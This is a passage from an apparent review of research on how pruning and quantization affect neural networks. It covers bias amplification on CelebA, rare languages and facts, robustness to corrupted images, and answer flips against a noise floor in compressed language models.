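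In another of the paper's experiments, the answer and the group were separate: the network predicted ethnicity, and its accuracy was compared across age groups. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst age groups shrank from 17.9 points at 30% sparsity to 13.4 points at 90%, while overall accuracy rose slightly, from 54.6% to 55.9%. The network was small and did not do the task well, but the result shows that more pruning does not always widen the gaps between groups.

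Tran and colleagues also propose a remedy: retraining the pruned network under the constraint that every group's loss equals the overall loss. In the same experiment, this cut the gap at 90% sparsity from 13.4 points to 5, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%. The method requires a group label for every training example.

### How much pruning it takes

In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) looked for the sparsity at which bias appears. They trained networks on CelebA, the celebrity photographs that Hooker and colleagues had used, to predict all 40 of its yes-or-no attributes, such as "wavy hair" and "smiling", at once. They pruned between 80% and 99.5% of the weights and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

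Pruning raised the networks' mean accuracy from 90.4% to 91.3% at 95% sparsity and 91.1% at 99.5%. Hooker and colleagues had found lower accuracy on CelebA at 90% sparsity, a difference that Iofinova and colleagues attribute to their own better pruning and longer training. Iofinova and colleagues removed the smallest weights in the whole network, whereas Hooker and colleagues removed the same fraction of weights from every layer. Using the same fraction for every layer removes useful weights from some layers while leaving unimportant ones in others.

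Their main measure is bias amplification, which shows whether a network exaggerates a link between an attribute and a group. Let $A$ be the true label for an attribute, $\tilde A$ the network's prediction and $I$ membership of the group. If the attribute is more common in the group, bias amplification is

$$BA=\Pr(I=1\mid\tilde A=1)-\Pr(I=1\mid A=1).$$

The first term is the group's share of the test images that the network labels with the attribute, and the second is the group's share of the test images that really have it. If women are 80% of the people who wear earrings but 85% of those the network labels as wearing them, the result is 0.05.

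Average bias amplification across the attributes rose only slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity and more clearly beyond that. The attributes with the most bias at high sparsity were mostly those with the most bias in the dense network, and bias in the dense network accounted for about 73% of the variation. A developer could therefore use the dense network to predict which attributes will be most biased after pruning.

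By contrast, pruning hardly changed the bias of networks trained on one attribute at a time, as Hooker and colleagues had done with blond hair, but their bias was already high before pruning. For "oval face", bias amplification with respect to sex was 0.15 in the dense single-attribute network and 0.04 in the dense network trained on all 40 attributes. Dense single-attribute networks were about as biased as jointly trained networks pruned to 99.5% sparsity. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that learning 40 tasks pushes a network towards more varied features, and that extreme pruning removes this variety. On this account, bias depends on how varied a network's remaining features are, and even a dense network can have too little variety.

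Average accuracy did not reveal other changes in the jointly trained networks. The share of uncertain predictions, with probabilities between 10% and 90%, roughly doubled from the dense networks to those at 99.5% sparsity. The dense networks predicted the less common answer only 90% as often as it occurred, and the sparsest ones only 81% as often. Part of this is easy to fix. When the researchers adjusted the cut-off for each attribute so that the network predicted it at the right rate on validation data, bias amplification almost disappeared up to 90% sparsity. The adjustment used no information about groups.

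They also tested a method of finding the images that compression affects that needs less computation than Hooker and colleagues' audit. The dense networks' predictions were much more likely to be uncertain on images where the dense and sparse networks disagreed than on other images. They then took the 5% of test images with the most uncertain dense predictions and replaced the sparse network's answers with human labels. At 99.5% sparsity, this reduced mean bias amplification by 23%, and replacing 10% reduced it by 35%. A developer who reviews the dense network's least certain answers would therefore catch some of the damage without training dozens of networks.

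These results do not contradict the error rates in the earlier CelebA study, because bias amplification compares the make-up of the people who receive a label. A network could keep that make-up the same while missing more people in every group. The human labels are also a weak standard for some attributes, because the raters saw the full photographs and the networks saw cropped ones in which a necktie, for example, is often out of view.

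### Rare languages

Language models allow a more direct test of the long-tail explanation because some languages have far less training text than others. Hooker co-authored the three main studies, and not all of their results support the original explanation.

In *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) pruned models that translate from English into Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and German. Pruning preserved translation quality on common types of sentence but reduced it on infrequent ones, as the explanation predicts. However, it improved translation of text very different from the training data. The researchers suggest that pruning stopped the models from memorising rare details of a small training set. When training data is scarce, the capacity that helps a model handle rare training examples may therefore make it worse at translating unfamiliar text.

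Ogueji and colleagues (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*, pruned a multilingual version of BERT while they fine-tuned it to recognise names in 40 languages. Under some pruning settings, compression helped the languages with little data instead of hurting them most.

In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio and colleagues (2024) tested quantized large language models and found the worst losses in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. These languages are not necessarily rare. Japanese, for example, has plenty of text online. Quantization lowered Japanese performance by an average of 1.7% on automatic tests, but human evaluators who judged answers to realistic prompts reported a 16.0% drop. Separate automatic scores for each language would keep an overall average from hiding a loss in one of them, but they would still have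 made this loss look minor.

### Rare facts

The prediction that compression falls hardest on rare inputs held up less well for factual questions. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 pruning and quantization methods to three language models with 8 or 9 billion weights (Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2). They divided PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, into three equal parts by how often people view the Wikipedia page for the person or thing each question is about. They call the most viewed third the head and the least viewed third the tail.

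The uncompressed models were about 30 points more accurate on the head than on the rest. To compare groups that start so far apart, Wu and colleagues computed the fraction of its original accuracy that each group kept,

$$r_g=\frac{\text{accuracy on group } g \text{ after compression}}{\text{accuracy on group } g \text{ before compression}}.$$

The tail retained a larger fraction than the head in 104 of the 105 combinations of model and compression setting. The difference was small for three common 4-bit quantization methods, where every group stayed within 5.3 percentage points of the model's overall retention. It was much larger for a form of pruning that removes half the weights in every small block. With this pruning, the tail's retention was 23 to 40 points above the model's overall retention, and the head's was 4 to 14 points below it.

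On a second set of questions, about films, books, academic work and general topics, the tail did better in only 82 of 105 combinations. So the result depends partly on the questions, but compression did not usually erase rare facts first on either set.

One reason may be that questions that are easy for people are not always easy for models. A model that has learned an obscure fact may have done so for a particular reason, such as an unusually clear source in its training data. Its correct answer may also be a guess. A model can often guess the sport of an obscure athlete or the language of an obscure film from the name alone, and compression could remove what the model learned about a specific person without changing the guess. Correct guesses would make up a larger share of the right answers in the tail, where models have learned less. Wu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

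The comparison also depends on whether the loss is measured as a share of the original accuracy or in percentage points. If accuracy falls from 50% to 40% on questions about famous people and from 10% to 8% on questions about obscure people, both groups keep 80% of their original accuracy, but users asking about famous people get five times as many new errors per question. The finding concerns only what compression removes. Nearly all the models that still worked remained more accurate on famous subjects, so users asking about obscure ones still get more wrong answers.

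These results fit poorly with the idea that the weights removed by compression mainly store rare information. They fit better with the evidence from images, where the rare cases that suffered were often already difficult for the dense network. When the dense model gets an obscure fact right, it was not necessarily close to getting it wrong.

### Confident mistakes and cancelling biases

Wu and colleagues also found that even mild compression of Llama, which left its average accuracy fairly stable, made it answer incorrectly 22% to 35% of the PopQA questions it had previously answered correctly. They then measured how confident the compressed model was in these new mistakes. They took the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to each piece of its answer, and used a fifth of the questions to rescale this score so that it matched how often answers with a given score were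 right.

Under mild to moderate compression, the median confidence in the new mistakes was usually between 0.4 and 0.6. For Llama with 4-bit weights, it was 0.60 on famous subjects and 0.50 on obscure ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that models often remain confident after losing knowledge. That conclusion is somewhat strong, because a score of 0.5 on this scale means that about half of such answers are wrong. A user could not rely on low confidence to identify the new mistakes, but the models had not become certain of them. The difference between famous and obscure subjects was inconsistent. Confidence was higher on famous subjects in 55 of the 105 PopQA combinations, about what chance would give.

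Very heavy compression sometimes improved a standard measure of calibration, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, even though the model had become useless. Some models with 2-bit weights were almost always wrong and had confidence near zero, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy.

To measure social bias, they used WinoBias, a set of sentences about 40 occupations in which a pronoun refers to one of the people mentioned. They counted how often each model preferred the stereotypical version, such as a male pronoun for a job that mostly men do. When they quantized Llama to 3 bits with a method called OmniQuant, the overall rate hardly changed, but the preference for stereotypes rose by about 6 points in sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 in sentences with female ones. Removing 15% of the model's layers raised the preference by about 7 points for male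 pronouns and lowered it by about 9 for female ones.

A developer who ran a bias benchmark as well as measuring accuracy would still have missed this change by looking only at the total score. The shifts for single occupations were even larger. After one kind of pruning, Llama's stereotypical preference for female secretaries fell from 71.9% to 18.8%, while the overall score fell by 2.2 points.

The secretary result is the largest of many comparisons, and luck inflates results that researchers select for their size. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 14 points to a drop of 78. Another of the largest shifts, a 37.5-point increase for people with Down's syndrome in a different model and benchmark, has an interval that includes zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger claims about subgroups would need an analysis that corrects for this selection. The changes also went in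 different directions, so the evidence is stronger for instability than for any general rule about which group compression harms.

### Noise, blur and other altered images

The other prediction is that compressed models perform badly on inputs unlike their training data. Hooker and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, fog and other corruptions to the ImageNet test photographs. The table shows top-1 accuracy on some of these corruptions and the drop in accuracy from the dense networks to those at 90% sparsity.

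| Test images | Dense (%) | 70% sparse (%) | 90% sparse (%) | Loss at 90% sparsity (points) | Loss as share of dense accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.68 | 75.02 | 72.60 | 4.1 | 5.3% |
| Changed brightness | 69.49 | 67.50 | 64.12 | 5.4 | 7.7% |
| Changed contrast | 42.30 | 41.34 | 38.04 | 4.3 | 10.1% |
| Zoom blur | 37.16 | 34.60 | 31.78 | 5.4 | 14.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43 | 42.01 | 32.88 | 12.6 | 27.6% |
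| Shot noise | 43.82 | 39.88 | 30.80 | 13.0 | 29.7% |
| Impulse noise | 42.23 | 37.91 | 25.29 | 16.9 | 40.1% |

(The paper's main text gives the largest relative drop, 40.11%, for shot noise, the grain that appears in photographs taken in low light. Its detailed results show that this figure belongs to impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with wrong values.)

The relative losses that Hooker and colleagues emphasise look large partly because the dense networks were already doing badly on corrupted images. Pruning lowered accuracy by about as many points on images with altered contrast as on ordinary ones, and the relative loss is twice as large only because accuracy before pruning was 42% instead of 77%. For the nine corruptions other than noise, accuracy fell by between 4 and 6 points, compared with 4.1 on ordinary images. This is close to what we would expect from accuracy on the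 line, where a model that is slightly worse on familiar images is also slightly worse on altered ones. Noise is the clear exception, with losses three to four times as large as on ordinary images.

At 70% sparsity, the pattern is similar but milder. Accuracy on ordinary images falls by 1.7 points, which many developers would accept, and accuracy under impulse noise falls by 4.3 points.

They also used ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Accuracy fell from 0.89% in the dense networks to 0.36% at 90% sparsity, a relative drop of 60%. The dense networks classified about 67 photographs correctly and the pruned ones about 27. Top-5 accuracy also fell, from 7.56% to 4.47%, a relative drop of 41%. But since the dense networks fail on nearly all these photographs, the result is weak evidence of how much harm pruning would do in practice.

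### How far a network can be pruned

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured a network's prune potential, which is the largest fraction of its weights that a developer can remove without raising its error by more than a chosen margin. They set the margin at 0.5 percentage points. Prune potential depends on the test images, so they computed it separately for ordinary photographs and for several kinds of altered ones.

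They trained each network, removed some weights, retrained the rest on the full original schedule, and repeated the cycle. The table gives the prune potential, in percent, for removing single weights and for removing whole filters, the units that detect a pattern across an image. The figures for altered images are averages over the corruptions.

| Network and training data | Weights, ordinary images | Weights, altered images | Filters, ordinary images | Filters, altered images |
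|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 85.4 | 66.3 |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8 | 63.6 | 13.7 | 13.5 |

Tests on ordinary photographs suggest that VGG16 and WRN16-8 can each safely lose 98% of their weights. On altered images, VGG16 could safely lose only 81%, while WRN16-8 could still lose almost 96%, a difference that the ordinary tests did not reveal. With some kinds of noise, almost any pruning made ResNet20 measurably worse.

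A prune potential of zero may reflect only slight harm. If pruning raised the error by 0.6 points at every sparsity, the network would miss the 0.5-point margin each time and score zero. Liebenwein and colleagues therefore also measured how much larger the accuracy gap between a pruned ResNet20 and its dense original was on altered images than on ordinary ones. This extra loss reached about 2 points for weight pruning and 3 for filter pruning, averaged over the corruptions. It grew with sparsity and also varied more from run to run.

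Pruning made the networks more fragile even though it preserved much of their original behaviour. On noisy images, the pruned networks agreed with their dense originals more often than a separately trained dense network did. They also made confident predictions from only the tenth of the pixels that mattered most to the original, which the separate network could not do.

Part of the fragility disappeared when the researchers added nine kinds of corruption to the training images and tested on others. ResNet20's prune potential stayed at around 85%, about what it had been on ordinary images, but it remained much lower for a few of the new corruptions. The test was also fairly easy, because both the training and the test images included noise, blur, weather and digital effects. An entirely new type of corruption might do more harm.

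They therefore advise against pruning if developers expect shifts they cannot predict, and recommend moderate pruning if developers know some of the shifts in advance. They recommend full pruning only if developers can account for every shift during training. They also recommend adding altered images during retraining. Taken literally, the first rule would forbid pruning in most products, since few developers can rule out unforeseen inputs. It also presents pruning as the main risk, although a dense network may fail on the same inputs.

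### Pruned networks that became more robust

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) argue that the earlier results came from unsuitable pruning methods or from networks that were too small. They compared six methods at sparsities from 50% to 95%, training five copies for each setting. They measured ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and robustness on a version of it with 15 kinds of corruption.

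Two of the methods are traditional. Fine-tuning trains a network, prunes it once and then trains it briefly at a low learning rate. Gradual magnitude pruning, which Hooker and colleagues used, removes weights throughout a single training run. Both methods made the networks less robust than the dense originals, especially at high sparsity, so the new study agrees with the earlier one on this point.

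The other four methods grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task by itself. In learning-rate rewinding, the researchers train the network, remove a fifth of the remaining weights, restart the learning-rate schedule and train again, repeating this until the network is sparse enough. Weight rewinding also resets the surviving weights to their values from early in the first run. The last two, edge-popup and biprop, never train the weights. They search a set of random weights for a subset that classifies well, and the versions tested here store each weight in a single bit.

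The table shows the ResNet-18 network's accuracy on corrupted images, with its accuracy on ordinary images in brackets. The dense network reached 73.7% on corrupted images and 95.1% on ordinary ones.

| Method | 80% sparse | 90% sparse | 95% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate rewinding | 75.7 (95.6) | 76.1 (95.6) | 75.6 (95.7) |
| Weight rewinding | 74.4 (94.9) | 74.3 (95.2) | 74.3 (95.1) |
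| Edge-popup | 74.4 (94.4) | 76.0 (94.1) | 73.4 (92.7) |
| Biprop | 74.3 (94.1) | 74.6 (93.6) | 73.4 (92.1) |

With learning-rate rewinding, a network pruned to 90% sparsity was 2.4 points more accurate than the dense one on corrupted images and slightly more accurate on ordinary images. At the same sparsity, edge-popup gained almost as much on corrupted images but lost a point on ordinary ones, and its advantage disappeared at 95%. At high sparsity, the two methods that search random weights worked better in larger networks of the same family, presumably because larger networks contain more good subsets of weights.

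The extra training might explain the gains. The dense networks trained for 160 passes through the data, whereas learning-rate rewinding adds almost a full training run after each round of pruning. It removes only a fifth of the remaining weights per round, so it takes 10 rounds to reach 90% sparsity and 13 to reach 95%. Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the method's components one at a time at 95% sparsity. A network that they pruned once and fine-tuned for longer scored 70.9% on corrupted images. Restarting the learning-rate schedule raised this to 72.6%, still below the dense network. The score reached at least 75% only when they split the pruning into four or more rounds. Longer fine-tuning was therefore not enough, but each round also adds training, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of gradual pruning from that of many restarts. A fairer comparison would give the dense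 network the same number of restarts.

The researchers also used a slightly different version of ResNet-18 for the dense model than for the two rewinding methods, because each version did better in its role. This difference could explain part of the 2.4-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because other network designs also showed improvements.

With a good pruning method, robustness depends far more on the choice of training images than on whether the network is pruned. Training with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training photograph, raised the dense network's accuracy on corrupted images from 73.7% to 89.2%. Pruning 90% of the weights by learning-rate rewinding then raised it to 89.8%.

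### Reconciling the two results on robustness

The pruning method does not as easily explain the disagreement with Liebenwein and colleagues, because they also retrained on the full schedule after each round, which amounts to learning-rate rewinding. Diffenderfer and colleagues point to network size. ResNet20 is small, and a small network has less spare capacity. WRN16-8 fits this explanation, since it is a wide network and its prune potential fell by only 2.3 points. VGG16 fits less well, because its prune potential fell by 17 points on altered images, even though it could lose just as many weights as WRN16-8 on ordinary ones.

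The two studies also summarise robustness differently. Diffenderfer and colleagues average accuracy over all 15 corruptions, so gains on fog and blur can hide a loss on noise, just as an average over classes can hide failures on some of them. Liebenwein and colleagues apply their 0.5-point margin to each corruption before averaging, so doing badly on one corruption lowers the result even if the network improves on all the others. A pruned network could therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

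Diffenderfer and colleagues partly address this with a more detailed test. They added wave patterns of many frequencies to the images, from broad bands to fine grain, and measured the error for each. In one of their networks at 80% sparsity, the methods that search random weights reduced errors across nearly the whole range, by up to 50 points for some patterns. The rewinding methods reduced errors by less, over much of the range, and the traditional methods raised them by up to 10 points at some frequencies. They do not know why only some ways of pruning help.

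### When each claim holds

The robustness experiments suggest revising the spare-capacity explanation. A network with a tenth of its original weights can match the dense one on corrupted images, so it does not need the other nine tenths to represent what it has learned, though it may need them while learning. Liebenwein and colleagues similarly propose that extra weights make ordinary training produce more robust networks, and that a developer who removes them can make up for part of the loss by training on altered images. But this works only for the kinds of alteration the developer included.

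The evidence that pruning weakens image classifiers on shifted inputs is therefore strongest for noise, for small networks, and for methods that prune once or during a single training run. Pruning can improve performance on shifted inputs when developers prune and retrain larger networks over many rounds, though most of the evidence for this comes from the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Few people can afford to retrain a large language model ten times, and the pruning methods that Wu and colleagues tested on language models involve no retraining. Those models are closer to the conditions in which pruning harmed image classifiers, although nobody has shown that results about noisy photographs carry over to text.

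Compression harms rare groups most clearly when it is severe and the dense model already performs poorly on them. With careful training, bias in the CelebA networks hardly grew until pruning had removed more than 95% of their weights. Rarity alone doesn't reliably predict harm, since pruning sometimes helped languages with little data, and obscure facts survived compression better than famous ones. A developer deciding which groups to check would do better to start with those on which the dense model is often wrong or has low confidence.

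## Are changed answers damage or noise?

When a dense model has low confidence in an answer, the answer may be wrong, or right by luck, so a compressed copy that answers differently isn't necessarily worse. To judge the copy, a developer has to count changes in both directions. Suppose that on a test of $N$ questions, $w$ answers go from right to wrong and $b$ go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy and the rate of right-wrong flips are

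$$\Delta A=\frac{b-w}{N},\qquad F=\frac{b+w}{N}.$$

The accuracy change depends on the difference between the number of answers that become right and the number that become wrong, while the flip rate depends on their sum. If a copy gets 500 answers newly wrong and 500 newly right, its accuracy stays the same even though 1,000 answers have changed.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, found almost exactly this pattern. They tested two "decision models" from Cloudflare, with 9 and 27 billion weights, which pick one option from a fixed list (for example, which of 77 topics a bank customer is writing about). On 31,275 public questions, a 4-bit copy of the larger model got six fewer answers right than the original, a loss of 0.02 percentage points. But 1,000 answers changed. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right,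 and 134 went from one wrong answer to another, which affects neither formula.

The table gives the counts for all eight copies. Q8_0 and Q4_K_M are formats for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. FP8 and NVFP4 are formats that recent Nvidia chips handle directly. The last column is the square root of the number of right-wrong flips. If a fair coin toss decided the direction of each flip, the net change would typically be about as large as this square root, and would be more than twice as large only about one time in twenty.

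| Model | Copy | Got worse | Got better | Wrong to wrong | Net change | Typical net change from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 8-bit (Q8_0) | 83 | 82 | 18 | −1 | 13 |
| 9B | 8-bit (FP8) | 193 | 129 | 52 | −64 | 18 |
| 9B | 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 527 | 413 | 168 | −114 | 31 |
| 9B | 4-bit (NVFP4) | 769 | 472 | 185 | −297 | 35 |
| 27B | 8-bit (Q8_0) | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 | 15 |
| 27B | 8-bit (FP8) | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 | 21 |
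| 27B | 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 | 29 |
| 27B | 4-bit (NVFP4) | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 | 36 |

Both NVFP4 copies and the smaller model's FP8 and Q4_K_M copies lost more than chance can plausibly explain. The other four copies' losses could be due to chance, although all eight net changes are negative.

Gains on one kind of question could also hide losses on another, which would be an aggregation failure. The 27B model's Q4_K_M copy shows no sign of this, since its accuracy did not change measurably on any of the twelve tasks the questions come from. A loss on some smaller group of questions could still have gone undetected.

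Few tests have 31,275 questions, and smaller ones miss real losses. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula for the smallest accuracy change that a comparison can reliably detect. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, it is at most about

$$2.8\sqrt{F/N}.$$

For the 27B model's Q4_K_M copy, the flip rate $F$ is 2.8%, so the full test can detect an accuracy change as small as 0.26 points. With the same flip rate but only 1,000 questions, the smallest detectable change is 1.5 points, so the test would often miss a real loss of one point.

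### Flips in language models

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models. They count only answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise their figures for multiple-choice tests by about 20% to 40%. Blagojevich and Sunderland include those changes, so the two papers' flip rates are not directly comparable. Rababah, Akcora and Leung (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, use a related measure, the overlap between the questions that the original and the copy get right.

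Dutta and colleagues applied six quantization schemes to the Llama 2 and Yi chat models and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by up to about 2%, while as many as 13.6% of answers flipped. Only the scheme that stored weights in 8 bits and left activations at 16 produced a negligible number of flips. Pruning weights or removing whole layers also steadily increased flips while barely changing accuracy. Harder tests had more flips. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, but only 3% to 6% on an easier test of physical common sense.

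It is odd that the gains nearly match the losses. An MMLU question has one right option and three wrong ones, so a random change should make a right answer wrong far more often than it makes a wrong answer right. Models also tend to have more right answers than wrong ones before the change.

Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, which they measure as the difference in probability between the top two options. On MMLU, the largest Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

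These rates explain most, but not all, of the balance. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. It then gets 30 of those (5.0%) wrong and changes 53 of its 400 wrong answers. If a third of the 53 become correct, it gains 18, and accuracy falls by 1.2 points. Accuracy would stay the same only if 57% of them became correct. Dutta and colleagues note that the share is usually above a third because the remaining options are not equally likely, and the right answer is often the model's second choice.

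When a question has only two options, every changed wrong answer becomes right. If the options are nearly tied, a model is right about half the time, so gains and losses cancel. A larger disturbance also changes answers with wider margins, which are more often right to begin with, so losses should exceed gains. The Cloudflare models fit this, since NVFP4 changed the most answers and had the largest net losses.

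Changed answers can cancel out in other scores too. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, studied 50 quantized models and found cases where up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

### Do copies with many flips write worse?

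If flips were harmless, compressed copies with many flips should write as well as their originals. Dutta and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, and had GPT-4 grade the replies out of 10. The largest Llama 2 model scored 7.43, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The larger Yi model scored 7.39, and its copies scored between 7.05 and 7.34. Among the larger models, copies with more flips on MMLU tended to have lower MT-Bench scores.

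GPT-4's grades are noisy, however. Two copies of the middle-sized Llama 2 model beat their original by about 0.3 points, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the grading. The same noise must affect the drops. The 8-bit scheme with almost no flips lowered the largest Llama model's score by 0.21, though that copy should have written nearly as well as the original. The other five copies lost between 0.37 and 0.63. Those drops are harder to explain as noise, but they are not much larger than the gains that the researchers explain that way.

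Dutta and colleagues also read the largest Llama model's replies themselves. They found problems in about 30 cases and describe ten. Asked to include only books published after 1980, the 4-bit copy listed one from 1954. Asked about a satellite that slows down, the original model gave the right physics, but the 8-bit and 4-bit copies both justified a wrong answer. These are real mistakes, but the researchers chose them as examples and describe their reading as subjective. They also write that flips are only a warning that two models behave differently, and may not lead to visibly worse results.

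### Near-ties and the noise floor

Even if all these counts are correct, most flips could be noise, because nearly any disturbance can reverse a near-tie. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) measured this in two language models with 4-bit weights and activations. When the original model's margin was below 0.1, 47% of choices changed in one model and 51% in the other, about what a coin toss would give.

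Like quantization, processing users' requests in batches can change a model's answers. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many requests are in the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) trained models to have wider margins and reduced the changes caused by batching by 35%, but the models lost 1.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy.

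To find out how many flips compression itself causes, researchers need a null comparison, the same measurement made on a change that should not matter. Hooker and colleagues' 16-bit networks happened to provide one for changed image labels. Blagojevich and Sunderland set out to measure several on the same questions, which gave them a "noise floor" for quantization. They used 2,400 questions, 200 from each task, and made four kinds of change:

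- stopping the server and starting it again with identical settings;
- switching the engine, the program that runs the model;
- processing eight requests at a time instead of one;
- switching the kernel, the low-level code for one of the model's calculations.

The table shows how many of the 2,400 answers changed, including changes from one wrong answer to another. vLLM is an engine commonly used on large servers.

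| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, 16-bit (two switches) | 6 and 8 | 16 and 13 |
| Batch size | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Quantization to 8 bits (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
| Quantization to 8 bits (FP8) | 51 | 39 |
| Quantization to 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
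| Quantization to 4 bits (NVFP4) | 139 | 136 |

The changes other than quantization that make up the noise floor altered 0% to 0.92% of answers. The 8-bit copies altered 0.88% to 2.12%, and the 4-bit copies 3.50% to 5.79%. Every 4-bit copy clearly altered more answers than each change in the noise floor. The 8-bit copies did so in 29 of 32 comparisons, and all three exceptions involved Q8_0.

Before analysing the quantization results, Blagojevich and Sunderland predicted that the FP8 copy would differ from its original no more than a model differs from itself after a restart, and that switching engines would change at least as many answers as 8-bit quantization. Both predictions failed. The sceptic is therefore wrong to attribute most flips in the 4-bit copies to ordinary variation between runs. For Q8_0, the answer depends on which restarts are used as the baseline. Its 21 and 25 flips are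 about as many as restarting an NVFP4 copy produces, but llama.cpp, the engine that ran Q8_0, gave identical results after every restart, so quantization must have caused these few flips.

One restart may give a poor estimate of the floor. A third start of the larger NVFP4 copy differed from the second on only 4 answers, while each differed from the first on 22. Developers also can't find the effect of quantization by subtracting the floor from the total, because the changes can cancel. Quantizing the 9B model to FP8 changed 51 answers within vLLM, but only 47 when Blagojevich and Sunderland also switched the engine. They recommend comparing the copy with its original on the same engine and restarting the copy more than once.

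These figures come from two models of one family on one machine, and other set-ups have different noise floors. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) changed the batch size and question order for Laya, a decision model with 421 million weights, and none of its 2,294 answers changed. By contrast, Blagojevich and Sunderland cite work in which changing only the engine moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

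A null comparison also has to suit the question. Some quantization methods choose their settings using a sample of data, called calibration data. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that an 8-bit conversion for phones changed 10.68% of answers, while drawing a new calibration sample changed 9.63%. The conversion lowered accuracy by 2.76 points, so it did damage even though the two percentages are close. Two damaged copies can differ from each other as much as they differ from the original. The comparison shows that the choice of calibration data strongly affects which answers change, but it does not measure what would happen without compression.

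Even a good null comparison shows only that compression caused the flips, not that they did harm. Most of the flips were close calls for the dense model. The 9B Cloudflare model gave its top option a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for all of the Q8_0 copy's flips, 98% of FP8's, 90% of Q4_K_M's and 86% of NVFP4's. Of the larger model's 19,233 answers with a probability of at least 90%, the NVFP4 copy changed 28 and the two 8-bit copies changed none. Changes to confident answers are rare, but they are the hardest to explain as near-ties, so a developer with limited time should read them first.

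### How well do margins predict flips?

If flips are mostly close calls, we should be able to predict how many there are from the original model's margins and the size of the disturbance. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tried this with reward models, which score possible replies so that developers can train a language model on the scores or pick the best reply. They quantized eight reward models to 4 bits with several methods and compared the models' choices before and after on 2,985 pairs of replies. In the most balanced case, accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%, with 60 choices changing from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

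Let $m$ be the dense model's margin between the two replies. Shewale and colleagues assume that quantization adds random noise to the margin, that the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that it does not depend on $m$. The choice flips if the noise outweighs the margin, which has probability

$$\Pr(\text{flip}\mid m)=\Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right).$$

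The formula gives 50% for an exact tie, 16% for a margin of $\sigma$, and 2.3% for a margin of $2\sigma$. It also explains why small models change more answers. In one model family, 24.9% of the smallest model's margins were below $2\sigma$, compared with 7.0% of the largest model's.

At least 89% of the flips did fall below $2\sigma$, but the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 settings with ordinary reward models, typically by 20% to 45%. It also predicted too few for some "generative judges", which are language models that read two replies and name the better one. For one of these judges it predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, but the actual rate was 37.6%, because many flips had margins three to five times $\sigma$, where a normal distribution allows almost none. The flips in at least one quantized judge were therefore not just noise around near-ties. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*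 similarly found that margins predicted which answers a well-behaved 8-bit conversion would change, but not what a badly behaved one would do.

Measuring the flip rate on a sample is often more accurate than predicting it with the formula. When Shewale and colleagues measured it on 200 problems and assumed the rest would have the same rate, they were off by 0.99 points on average, compared with 2.35 for the formula. When they moved to a different dataset, the formula was more accurate, with an error of about 1 point or less, while the measured flip rate was off by 3.4 points.

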